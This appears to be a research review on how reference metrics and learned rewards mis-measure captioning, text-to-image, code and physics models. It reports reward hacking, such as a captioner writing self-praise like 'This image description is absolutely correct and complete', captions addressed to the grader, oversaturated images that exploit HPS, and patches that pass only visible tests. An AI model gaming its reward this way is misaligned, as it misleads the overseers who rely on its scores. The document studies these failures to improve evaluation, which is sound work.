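With one image encoder, plain CLIP-S training gave a CIDEr score of 1.1 and about 11 repeated words per caption. Self-Cap raised CIDEr to 81.4 and cut repeated words to 2.6, compared with 1.5 for the supervised model. The policy's own failures were much more useful than reference captions corrupted by hand (by repeating, removing or swapping words), which raised CIDEr to only 41.2.

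Self-Cap still has the evaluation problem. The references served as the correct examples for the reward, so a higher CIDEr score is partly what the reward was built to produce. The retrieval test again used CLIP, and there was no human study.

*Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization*, by Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues (2024), changed the training method instead. In their system, DiCO, the captioner writes five candidates for an image, and a CLIP-based score picks the best. The captioner then trains with a DPO-like loss that favors the winner over the other four. With PAC-S as the score, CIDEr fell from 126.6 to 89.1. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same score reduced it to 51.1, even though the researchers stopped that run after its first epoch. They stopped there because a version of the score that includes the references was at its highest.

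The DiCO team's human study included the captions that Cho and colleagues had left out. People compared DiCO's captions with those of other systems on a sample of 1,000 test images, and a tie counted as half a vote for each side.

| Compared with DiCO | CIDEr | More helpful to someone who can't see the image | More correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues, CLIP-S only | 11.2 | 11.2% | 17.9% |
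| Cho and colleagues, with grammar | 71.0 | 41.3% | 36.7% |
| BLIP-2 | 145.8 | 49.1% | 48.6% |

The grammar model did far better than the CLIP-S model when each was compared with the same rival. The CLIP search had ranked them in the opposite order, so this result confirms that the CLIP-S model had gamed its reward. BLIP-2, a much larger captioning system, scored 57 points higher than DiCO on CIDEr, yet people liked the two about equally. The study did not include DiCO's own starting model, so it doesn't show whether the captions improved as CIDEr fell.

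### Detailed captions from newer models

Newer models write paragraphs instead of single sentences. *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) collected 6,522 votes on pairs of detailed descriptions by 14 models and by human writers. The voters were graduate students, who spent an average of 142 seconds on each pair. They rated GPT-4o's descriptions about as highly as the carefully written human ones, or higher. When two students judged the same pair, they agreed 78% of the time.

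Neither CIDEr nor CLIP-S, the two scores in the 2022 experiment, ranked these models correctly. The rank correlation with the human ranking was −0.28 for CIDEr, −0.57 for CLIP-S and −0.23 for a version of CLIP-S for longer texts, so the models that people liked tended to score lower. With GPT-4o as the judge, the correlation was 0.93. *MONET* (2026) found better agreement between people and encoders that accept longer texts, but its comparison included original captions and an older captioner, both of which got lower scores from people and from encoders.

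Training on a judge model's scores can still either improve captions or lead the model to game the reward. *RubiCap* (Huang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. One reward was a vision-language model's score from 0 to 10 for a caption's quality relative to a reference. Another, the paper's own method, was the weighted share of items that a caption satisfied on a checklist written for its image. A strong model wrote each checklist from details that most of five other models had mentioned but the policy had missed or gotten wrong.

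| Policy and reward | BLEU | GPT-4.1 preferred it to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, score from 0 to 10 | 8.05 → 6.56 | 67.2% |
| 7 billion, checklist | 8.05 → 7.53 | 70.8% |
| 3 billion, score from 0 to 10 | 6.50 → 0.01 | 7.8% |
| 3 billion, checklist | 6.50 → 8.05 | 68.6% |

The same 0-to-10 reward lowered BLEU for both policies, but only the smaller one collapsed. For most test images, it produced praise for its own caption instead of a description of the picture, such as "This image description is absolutely correct and complete." A drop in BLEU to almost zero was again a reliable warning of collapse. The judge preferred the captions produced when BLEU fell moderately.

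Human annotators provided a more independent check on the larger checklist model. They compared its captions with those of three other models and with the references, without knowing the sources, and chose its captions in 70% of the comparisons. They also preferred its captions to the references, which a language model had edited from three people's spoken descriptions of each image. The references sometimes left out labels and names that were hard to transcribe, but their object counts were more accurate.

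A reward can also avoid rating the caption directly. Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, gave the caption to a language model that couldn't see the image and used its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the image as the reward. They chose this because judge models can be exploited through captions that are too long or too short. Huang, Salekin and colleagues found that the resulting captioner often added a remark that its description "should provide a pure text model with sufficient information" to answer questions. The remark describes nothing in the image, but the reward didn't penalize it. Nor would it penalize invented details that none of the questions cover. *CCCaption* (2026) lists wordiness and severe hallucination among the problems of captioners trained by reinforcement learning, and uses separate rewards for completeness and correctness to counter them.

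## Text-to-image models that score worse on other measures

Very different pictures can suit the same text-to-image prompt, so comparing each output with a single reference photo makes little sense. The usual reference metric, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), instead compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A lower FID means a closer match.

### How FID compares two sets of images

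FID relies on Inception, a neural network that learned to name the objects in photos. The calculation has three steps:

1. Run every image in both sets through the network and keep 2,048 numbers, called features, that describe each image.
2. For each set, compute the average of every feature and the way the features vary together.
3. Compare the two sets of statistics.

In symbols,

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2) )

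where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the real and generated images, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With a single feature, the formula reduces to

FID = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations. Suppose that this one feature is how vivid the colors are, and that real photos average 5 with a standard deviation of 2. A model whose images have the same average and spread gets a perfect FID of 0. A model whose images average 7 with a standard deviation of 1 gets 4 + 1 = 5, even if people like vivid pictures and prefer every one of them.

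The FID formula has no term for the quality of any single image, and it doesn't use the prompts. If half the prompts ask for a cat and half for a dog, a model that always draws the wrong animal can have the same FID as one that always draws the right animal.

### More votes with a worse FID

FID can rank image models very differently than people do. In *SDXL*, Podell, English and colleagues (2023) asked users to pick their favorite of four pictures, two by versions of the new model SDXL and two by its predecessors, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1. The SDXL versions received 48.4% and 36.9% of the votes, and the predecessors 7.9% and 6.7%. But SDXL had the worst FID of the three models on 10,000 images and captions from COCO, the photo collection also used for captioning.

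Gaming a learned reward can't explain this result, because SDXL's training didn't use one. The team trained a network three times as large as the previous one on ordinary image data, at increasing resolutions. The choice of references is a likelier explanation. COCO contains everyday photos, while users also want paintings, posters and dramatic lighting. Podell and colleagues cite earlier work in which FID on COCO was negatively correlated with how attractive the images were. Their study compared SDXL with older models, not with real photos, so it shows that SDXL improved on those models but not that its images surpassed the references.

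The team still considered FID reasonable for ImageNet, the labeled photo collection on which the Inception network was trained, and used it there to compare ways of handling small training images. The FID was 43.8 when they discarded the small images, 39.8 when they kept them, and 36.5 when they also told the model each image's original size.

*BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) found a similar mismatch. It used five models to generate portraits of people in 151 occupations and had visitors to a website vote on pairs of images. DALL-E 3 had the best FID, at 77.3, but came last in the votes on image quality. FLUX.1-dev, which was third on FID at 81.0, came first. The fitted ratings, 1,176 for FLUX.1-dev and 868 for DALL-E 3, imply that voters would choose FLUX.1-dev over DALL-E 3 about 85% of the time.

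This evidence is weaker than the SDXL result. The site collected 459 comparisons, or about 46 for each pair of models, and the FID references were a set of face photos. DALL-E 3 also produced the most even mix of genders and ethnicities. That may have helped its FID, since FID improves when the spread of the images matches that of the references, but Klassert and colleagues didn't test this.

### Three rewards for one image model

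Similar disagreements appear when a model does train on a learned reward. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained an open image model, Janus-Pro, on three kinds of reward. HPS, a version of CLIP trained on people's choices between images, predicts which picture people will prefer. GDino, an object detector, checks whether the requested objects are present. ORM, a fine-tuned vision-language model, evaluates whether the picture matches the prompt. They also trained a version of the model on HPS and GDino combined. Training lasted about 3,000 steps.

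Each reward rose when a model was trained on it, but measures of other kinds fell. Training on GDino or ORM lowered HPS and two scores for visual quality. Training on HPS lowered the scores for correct objects and for matching the prompt. The model trained on HPS made vivid, oversaturated images, while the models trained on GDino and ORM made simple scenes with the objects in the center.

The scores of the HPS run began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. The paper's wording suggests that HPS itself also fell. If it did, this was a breakdown of training rather than gaming, because the reward keeps rising when a model games it.

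Hong and colleagues call the disagreement between measures "a direct manifestation of reward hacking", but their results on a separate benchmark, WISE, don't support such a general conclusion. WISE's prompts require some knowledge. For example, an image for "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should show mooncakes. GPT-4o rates how well each image fits the prompt's meaning (consistency) and how realistic it looks.

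| Reward | Consistency, 1 billion parameters | Realism, 1 billion | Consistency, 7 billion | Realism, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.434 | 0.547 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.416 | 0.475 |
| GDino | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.445 | 0.517 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.442 | 0.580 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.478 | 0.570 |

At the smaller size, every reward-trained model scored above the starting model on both measures. At the larger size, the HPS model scored below the starting model on both, and the GDino model scored below it on realism. But the training curves showed similar disagreement between the measures at both sizes, so that disagreement alone can't show whether a model has improved or declined.

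The paper doesn't say which checkpoints GPT-4o rated. If the HPS images came from before step 1,200, the table shows that model before its collapse, and later checkpoints may have been much worse. GPT-4o may also favor some of the same image qualities as the rewards. The small HPS model scored 0.757 on another benchmark's measure of faithfulness, slightly below its starting model's 0.764.

The evidence of damage is stronger for the large HPS model, which scored below its starting model overall on all three of the team's benchmarks. The results may differ because the small model started out much weaker and had more room to improve before the errors in HPS mattered.

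### Flaws that anyone can see

The trained models' pictures also contained impossibly shaped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether reward models give lower scores to images with such artifacts, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but people had marked only one as containing artifacts. A scorer got 1 point for rating the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

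| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

With 202 pairs, guessing would give an accuracy between about 0.43 and 0.57 in most tests, so HPS did no better than chance. Aesthetic Score, which rates attractiveness, tended to score the flawed images higher. GDino usually gave both images the same score. ArtifactReward is the team's own detector, a vision-language model that checks pictures for unrealistic artifacts. The team refined the detector's instructions on about 200 labeled images and doesn't say whether these were separate from the test pairs. If they overlap, 0.80 overstates the detector's accuracy.

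A reward that doesn't register a flaw neither prevents nor encourages it. A policy gains from artifacts only if they tend to come with something that raises the reward, such as extra color or an object that is easier to detect. The test therefore shows that the rewards failed to penalize artifacts, but not that the policies exploited this. The detector's scores also didn't rise meaningfully during ordinary training, so training at least didn't remove the artifacts. To show that training caused them, one would need evidence that they became more common than in the starting model's pictures. Image models make such mistakes without any reward. Podell and colleagues, for example, list badly drawn hands among SDXL's failures.

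An increase in artifacts is much stronger evidence of gaming than a fallen reference score. A reference score can fall because of a change in style, a conflict between goals or a real improvement, but hardly anyone wants images with malformed bodies. Suppose that malformed bodies become more common in 60% of runs that game the reward and in 5% of runs that really improve. Seeing this increase would multiply the odds of gaming by 12, whereas the fallen reference score in the earlier example hardly changed them.

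Whether some visible changes are errors depends on the prompt. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) shows a picture from a model trained on HPSv3, a later version of HPS. The prompt was for a cone-shaped chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. The model added a person, and the picture still got a high HPSv3 score. The extra person is clearly wrong here, but would be a reasonable artistic choice for a prompt such as "a country road in an Impressionist style".

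### Conflicting goals

A score can also fall because two real goals conflict. Suppose a prompt asks for a portrait in a crowded market. Blurring the crowd may make the picture more attractive, but an object detector will find fewer people in it. Both scores would be accurate. If the model were exploiting the reward instead, the attractiveness score would rise without the picture becoming more attractive.

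The scores alone look the same whether a model is improving or gaming its reward. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained an image model only on CLIP's score for how well a picture matches its prompt. After 400 steps, this score had risen by 7.3% and a related one by 6.2%, while two scores meant to predict human preference had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%. The paper presents this as a conflict between goals, but elsewhere it treats the same kind of pattern, one reward rising while others fall, as a way to detect reward hacking. By the paper's definition, hacking requires people to judge the images worse, and these figures include no human judgments.

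Ba and colleagues collected human judgments of a model they had trained on several rewards together. On one set of prompts, its pictures scored higher on CLIP than the starting model's pictures only 43.6% of the time, although their average CLIP score was higher. On another set, ten annotators preferred its pictures to the starting model's 76.3% of the time. A model can therefore score lower on one measure for most prompts and still make pictures that people prefer.

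Developers can test whether a conflict between two goals is avoidable by adding the neglected goal to the reward and training again. If it is unavoidable, a gain on one goal will bring a loss on the other. Hong and colleagues did this by adding their artifact detector to HPS. For the large model, realism rose from 0.475 to 0.661, well above the starting model's 0.547, and consistency rose slightly. GPT-4o's rating for attractiveness fell from 0.653 to 0.582 but stayed above the starting model's 0.553. Most of the lost realism was therefore avoidable, but some of the gain in attractiveness conflicted with realism, perhaps because it came from oversaturated colors.

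*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same result with a stronger model, FLUX.2-dev, and a reward trained on about 5 million human votes. An AI judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared the trained model's pictures with the base model's. Training on the preference reward alone gave a win rate of 50.7% at best. The judge rated the pictures less faithful to their prompts as training continued, though about as attractive as before or more so. Adding checklists for requested content and unwanted additions raised the overall win rate to 64.2%.

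These experiments show that much of the loss was avoidable. They don't prove that the policies exploited errors in the reward, because a policy may also get worse at something its reward hardly measures. Developers would repair the two faults in similar ways, and neither is a reason to ignore the fallen score.

### A preference score kept out of training

Researchers can also track a second preference score that isn't used in training. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, trained image models on their own reward and tracked PickScore, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between images. In a run of 150 steps, both scores rose. In much longer runs with a different training method, PickScore stalled or declined, while the reward fluctuated or leveled off. By step 780, some pictures contained people who weren't in the prompt, and others had drifted toward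 an anime style.

As in the simulations with a known true reward, checking at several strengths of optimization revealed more than a single final comparison would have. The curves suggested a problem, and Liu and colleagues identified the failures by looking at example pictures. But they didn't collect human ratings of the trained models, so PickScore may not have peaked where people would have liked the pictures best.

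PickScore is fairly weak at predicting human preferences. Across four collections of human choices, it identified the preferred image 69.5% of the time on average, compared with 71.5% for the reward model it was used to check. The two models have different architectures and training data, but both were trained on people's choices between images, so they may score the same things too low.

The FLUX.2-dev experiments suggest one such shared weakness. When Ban and colleagues trained on PickScore alone, the judge's ratings of how faithfully the pictures matched their prompts again fell steadily. The same happened with the separately trained vote-based reward. Someone training on one of these rewards could see the other rise and not notice that requested objects were disappearing. As with related metrics in translation, a fall in the held-out score is therefore more informative than a rise.

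### Does penalizing drift block real improvement?

The KL penalty is a standard safeguard for image models too, as *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) notes. *GARDO* (2025) gives a formula that shows its cost. Under the best policy for a given penalty, the relative probability of two images A and B is

*p*(A) / *p*(B) = [ π₀(A) / π₀(B) ] × exp( ( *r*(A) − *r*(B) ) / β )

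where π₀ is the starting model, *r* the learned reward and β the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the starting model produces A and B equally often and that A scores 1 point higher. With β at 0.5, the policy makes A 7.4 times as often as B. With β at 2, it makes A only 1.6 times as often. The penalty has the same effect whether A is really better or only exploits an error in the reward. A uniform penalty therefore holds back real improvement as much as gaming. As *GARDO* points out, the reward causes hacking only where it ranks images in the wrong order, which is a good reason to apply the penalty selectively.

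In *iADD* (2026), a KL penalty reduced exploitation of the reward, but the penalized model didn't match the paper's own method run without a penalty. The comparison measured only reward and image diversity, so it's unclear how much of the difference was real quality. With language models, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) tested repeatedly resetting the model from which the penalty measures drift. The learned reward ended up in about the same range as in a single run without resets, but the true reward was significantly higher. How far a penalty lets the policy drift may therefore matter less than the path the policy takes.

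The choice of starting model also affects what the policy learns. Image models normally run with guidance, a setting that pushes each picture harder toward its prompt. According to *When Anchors Shift the Target* (2026), measuring drift from the guided model instead of the unguided one has the same effect as adding a reward of

τ log( probability with guidance / probability without it )

where τ is the strength of the penalty. If guidance makes a picture 20 times as probable and τ is 0.1, the picture gains 0.3 points. The unguided model can be much weaker, so staying close to it may mean staying close to worse pictures.

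Ban and colleagues penalized only particular kinds of drift. They reviewed 205 failures of their first trained model and found two recurring problems: garbled text that nobody had requested, and cinematic photorealism where the prompt asked for a storybook or cartoon style. Their check for unwanted photorealism works as follows:

1. If the prompt doesn't ask for a non-photographic style, skip the check.
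2. Otherwise, generate a picture for the same prompt with the frozen base model.
3. Show both pictures to a vision-language model, in both orders, and ask which is more photorealistic.
4. If it chooses the new picture, cancel any positive preference reward that picture earned.

When a picture fails the checks, cancellation changes a preference reward of 1.5 to 0 but leaves one of −0.4 unchanged. Pictures that pass earn nothing extra, so the policy can't raise its reward just by passing the checks. Giving points for passing instead produced a win rate of 52.6% against the base model, compared with 63.5% for cancellation.

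Applying the checks to every prompt lowered the win rate from 63.5% to 55.9%. The check for garbled text already covered every prompt, so the drop probably came from penalizing photorealism in response to prompts that called for it. People who ask for a photo want it to look like one, so moving further from the base model toward photorealism is an improvement for those prompts. With PickScore as the preference reward, the win rate hardly changed (57.1% and 57.0%), so how much a badly targeted penalty lowers the win rate depends on which images the preference reward scores highly.

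Even the targeted checks didn't raise the overall win rate, which was 64.2% without them. With the checks, a larger share of the model's wins came from faithfulness and clean text, and a smaller share from composition and style. Averaging the weights of the models trained with and without the checks gave the highest win rate, 66.0%. These figures come from single runs and an AI judge.

The team also entered two of the models in a public arena where people choose between pictures without knowing which model made them. The base model was rated 1,133, the model trained without the drift checks 1,190, and the averaged model 1,202. The 69-point gain from the base to the averaged model means people would prefer the averaged model's picture about 60% of the time. This is good evidence of real improvement, but the model trained without the checks had already gained 57 of those points. The remaining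 12 are within the margin of error, and the arena didn't include the model trained with the checks alone.

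## Programs and calculations checked against tests and answer keys

References for code and physics ought to be more trustworthy than references for pictures, because a program either works or doesn't and a calculation has a right answer, while people can reasonably disagree about whether a picture is good. Developers use three kinds of reference for code, and each rejects some good code and accepts some bad code. They can measure how closely a program resembles a solution that a person wrote, run tests that the model hasn't seen, or ask the people who maintain the software whether they would accept it.

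### A wrong program that resembles the reference

Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the reference solution is

```
def largest(xs):
    best = xs[0]
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

Changing `>` to `<` makes this program return the smallest number instead. A correct alternative uses Python's built-in function:

```
def largest(xs):
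    return max(xs)
```

| Program | Result for [3, 8, 5] | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Reference with `<` in place of `>` | 3 | 0.90 |
| Two-line version with `max` | 8 | 0.12 |

BLEU here treats every name, keyword and symbol as a word. The wrong program shares 26 of its 27 words with the reference, along with most of its longer word sequences. The correct program has much lower precisions for sequences of one to four words (8/11, 5/10, 4/9 and 3/8). It also has only 11 words, so the brevity penalty cuts its score from 0.50 to 0.12.

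CodeBLEU adapts the metric to code. *Neural Machine Translation for Code Generation* (2023) describes it as a weighted sum of four parts,

CodeBLEU = α BLEU + β BLEU(weighted) + γ Match(syntax) + δ Match(data flow)

The weighted BLEU gives more credit for keywords such as "return". The syntax match compares the nested structure of the two programs, and the data-flow match compares how values pass from one variable to another. None of these helps in the example, because the wrong program has the same structure as the reference apart from one operator, and values pass between its variables in the same way.

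Measurements on real programs agree with the example. *CodeBERTScore* (2023) compared similarity scores with whether programs worked, on short programming problems in four languages. Rank correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.48 for BLEU and from 0.18 to 0.50 for CodeBLEU. *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation* (2024) cites a systematic study in which CodeBLEU did no better than general machine translation metrics. *Improving ChatGPT Prompt for Code Generation* (2023) checked 100 programs that ChatGPT had written from descriptions with the best-performing prompts, and only 31 behaved the same way as the reference. Some of the other 69 may have been reasonable readings of a vague description, since 59 of 100 matched when the task was to translate existing C# code into Java.

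A fall in BLEU or CodeBLEU during reward training is therefore very weak evidence about whether the programs still work. Most researchers now test the programs instead.

### Hidden tests on real software

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, takes its tasks from issues that developers resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue description and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of code changes). A grader then runs two groups of hidden tests. One group fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while the other checks that unrelated features still work. OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and released the best 500 in 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

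Tests can reject correct patches and accept wrong ones. If *q* is the share of patches that are correct, *r* the share of correct patches that the tests reject, and *a* the share of wrong patches that they accept, then

pass rate = *q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*)*a*

Suppose that 60% of a model's patches are correct, and that the tests reject 5% of correct patches and accept 10% of incorrect ones. The pass rate is 61%. After reward training, 70% of the patches are correct, but the tests reject 20% of the correct ones because the model now solves problems in ways the test writers didn't expect. The pass rate falls to 59%. It would also fall to about 59% if the tests' error rates stayed the same and the share of correct patches dropped to 58%.

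Researchers therefore need to measure the two error rates separately. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) does this for AI-written tests by running them on pools of correct and incorrect patches for 619 tasks. Wu, Feng and colleagues (*Patch correctness in automated program repair*, 2026) report that the best configuration detected the original bug and accepted the reference fix on 59.3% of tasks. Its tests also accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one on only 9.2% of tasks. These correctness labels came from each benchmark's official tests, so they include those tests' errors.

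### Correct patches that the tests reject

OpenAI audited the tests in SWE-bench Verified because progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The audit, reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found.

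They judged 82 of the tasks (59.4%) to have serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 49 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation that the description didn't ask for. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentions, so a patch without a function of that name fails immediately, even if it fixes the issue. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features the description didn't mention. One description covers only a missing root in a mathematical function, but the tests check all three issues that the original developers fixed at once. The remaining seven tasks had other flaws.

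The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and flawed tests are a common reason for failing. But even if every other task were sound, 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, would be flawed. The research group Epoch AI had estimated only 5% to 10%.

A model can also pass an unfair test because it has memorized the reference. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly require, and the model's written reasoning included the parameter, recalled from the software's release history. A policy that lost some of this memorized information during reward training would pass fewer tests without becoming worse at programming.

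OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as possibly broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 of them (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate group of engineers, five per task, confirmed 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

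The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, even a model that solved every sound task would have to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach that score. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests are too lenient. The engineers chose lenient tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents for 4.1%.

### Wrong patches that the tests accept

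To save time, SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original developers changed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all the developers' tests on patches that had already passed, and 7.8% of the patches failed. The researchers also generated new inputs and compared each patch's behavior with that of the reference patch. According to Wu and colleagues, this flagged 260 of the 877 patches, including 215 that the developers' tests had not caught.

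A difference in behavior isn't always an error, since the issue may not specify every behavior. The researchers examined 77 of the suspicious patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. The share of incorrect patches in this sample is 29% if the uncertain ones count as correct, 85% if they are left out, and 95% if they count as incorrect.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests by targeting code that the existing ones didn't reach and by creating plausible but wrong patches for the tests to catch. The new tests rejected 19.8% of the patches that had passed, and the best system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. However, stronger tests can be unfairly strict. Wu and colleagues note that *SWE-ABS* had to revise or remove new tests that depended on details of the reference patch in 53 of the 500 tasks.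 Some of the remaining rejections may be unfair.

When a model works directly against the tests, a larger share of the patches that pass are wrong. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which models revised their patches using AI-written tests, and the results were then checked with the benchmark's own tests.

| Model | Stage | Passed the visible tests | Also passed the hidden tests | Failed the hidden tests |
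|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Before revision | 229 | 179 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After revision | 251 | 187 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | Before revision | 176 | 118 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o | After revision | 198 | 127 | 71 (35.9%) |

Revision gave each model 22 more patches that passed the visible tests, but only 8 or 9 of these also passed the hidden tests. The larger increase was therefore in patches that passed only the visible tests. No reward training was involved, but a learned reward can produce the same mixture of real and false gains.

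### What maintainers would accept

Working code can still be unusable if it is hard to read or breaks a project's conventions. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares test results with the decisions of people responsible for the software. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches for 95 issues. The patches came from five AI models released in 2024 and 2025, but the maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

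The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only about 68% of these, so some rejections reflect the reviewer's standards or mood. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline. On average, the adjusted rate was still 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Even after the adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

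The published error bars leave out the uncertainty in the baseline. The baseline comes from 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50% with the measured baseline, but ranges from 42% to 62% across those plausible baselines. The reviewers may also have recognized some of the human patches, which would make the baseline too high. The models had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human contributor normally would.

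Maintainers rejected patches for reasons that included failing to fix the issue, breaking other code and poor code quality. Tests can detect only the first two. METR found that most of the progress between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in code quality, so a pass rate would have missed much of it. A policy trained on a reward for readable code could write patches that maintainers prefer but that pass slightly fewer tests.

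The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark, but OpenAI had selected tasks that its model kept failing. The maintainers' sample is also too small to support a firm conclusion, since with one issue in 27, the true rate could be as high as 19%.

### Physics answers that corrected the key

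The clearest recent case of outputs better than the references comes from theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems and their solutions from experts. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. Most answers are numbers that nobody could guess. One problem is to calculate how often axions, which are hypothetical particles, turn into photons inside a solid, for two given masses.

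OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access and the ability to run code, got 49 of the 50 right. The first round of grading had marked several of these answers wrong. When the team took the disagreements back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer.

This is strong evidence because the experts had no obvious reason to favor the model over their own work and the corrected results matched. Two calculations with different mistakes rarely produce the same long number. Astra would have scored lower under the original key because it had done better than the people who wrote the key.

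The size of the effect is unclear because the paper says only "several", and it doesn't describe the experts' second look as blind. Some experts had used AI tools for their solutions, so the answer key wasn't fully independent of AI. The team also changed the key for two problems with ambiguous conventions to accept the choices the models had made. The study compares finished models, so it shows that a model can surpass its references but not that a score fell during training for this reason.

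A match with the key is also good but not conclusive evidence in this setting. Many problems adapt published work, and if the published formula contains an error, the expert and the model could both copy it. Their answers would then match, and nobody would notice the error.

### How one-sided checking inflates a score

In the earlier 1,000-item example, experts reviewed the disagreements of both models. If they review only the new model's apparent failures, it can seem better than the old model when it isn't. Suppose a test has 200 items, and the key is wrong on 20 of them. The models before and after reward training are equally good. Each is right on 160 of the 180 items with correct keys and on 12 of the 20 faulty ones. Each also repeats the key's error on 3 faulty items, so each matches the key on 163 items in total. Both models are right on 8 of the faulty items, and only the new one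 is right on 4 more. The old model repeats the key's error on 2 of those 4. Both models repeat the key's error on one other item.

| What the experts review | Old policy's score | New policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 163 (81.5%) | 163 (81.5%) |
| New policy's failures, with credit only for the new policy | 163 (81.5%) | 175 (87.5%) |
| New policy's failures, then both regraded with the corrected key | 171 (85.5%) | 175 (87.5%) |
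| Failures of either policy, then both regraded | 173 (86.5%) | 173 (86.5%) |
| Every item | 172 (86.0%) | 172 (86.0%) |

The new policy appears to gain 6 points although it is no better than the old one. Applying the corrected key to both policies still leaves a false lead of 2 points, because the experts found the key's errors that lowered the new policy's score but missed the three it had repeated, and the old policy was right on two of those. The lead disappears only when the experts review both policies' failures. Both scores are then still one item too high, because both policies repeat the key's error on that item, so it is never marked as a failure and the experts don't review it.

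Experts who know which answer came from the new model may also give it the benefit of the doubt. The new policy disagrees with the key on 37 items and is wrong on 25 of them. If the experts wrongly accept 10% of those, they add more than another point to its score. A fairer procedure has these steps:

1. Collect answers from the old policy, the new policy and preferably an unrelated system.
2. Select every item on which any of them disagrees with the key, or a random sample if there are too many.
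3. Add a random sample of items on which they all agree with the key.
4. Remove the names, shuffle the answers, include the key's answer among them, and have experts judge each one against the task itself.
5. Allow the experts to answer "undecided", and report how the result changes if those items count as right or wrong.
6. Correct the key and regrade every system.

Checking a sample of agreements can turn up errors. Wu and colleagues describe a check of 257 patches that earlier researchers had labeled correct. Generated tests flagged 16 of them, and a closer look found that 10 were mislabeled and 6 were false alarms. The sample must be fairly large, though, because even if 50 sampled agreements contain no errors, as many as 6% of all agreements could still be wrong.

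Using more experts doesn't always give a clear result. When 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, the five assigned to each patch all agreed on only 62% of them. The developers hadn't worked on the original projects, so even a unanimous group could be wrong about what the software was supposed to do.

### Removing the loophole

Adjudication can show which answers are right, but not how the model arrived at them. The model may have found a correct answer already written somewhere instead of working it out. To test this, researchers can remove the suspected shortcut and see whether the score drops. If it does, the shortcut contributed to the model's success.

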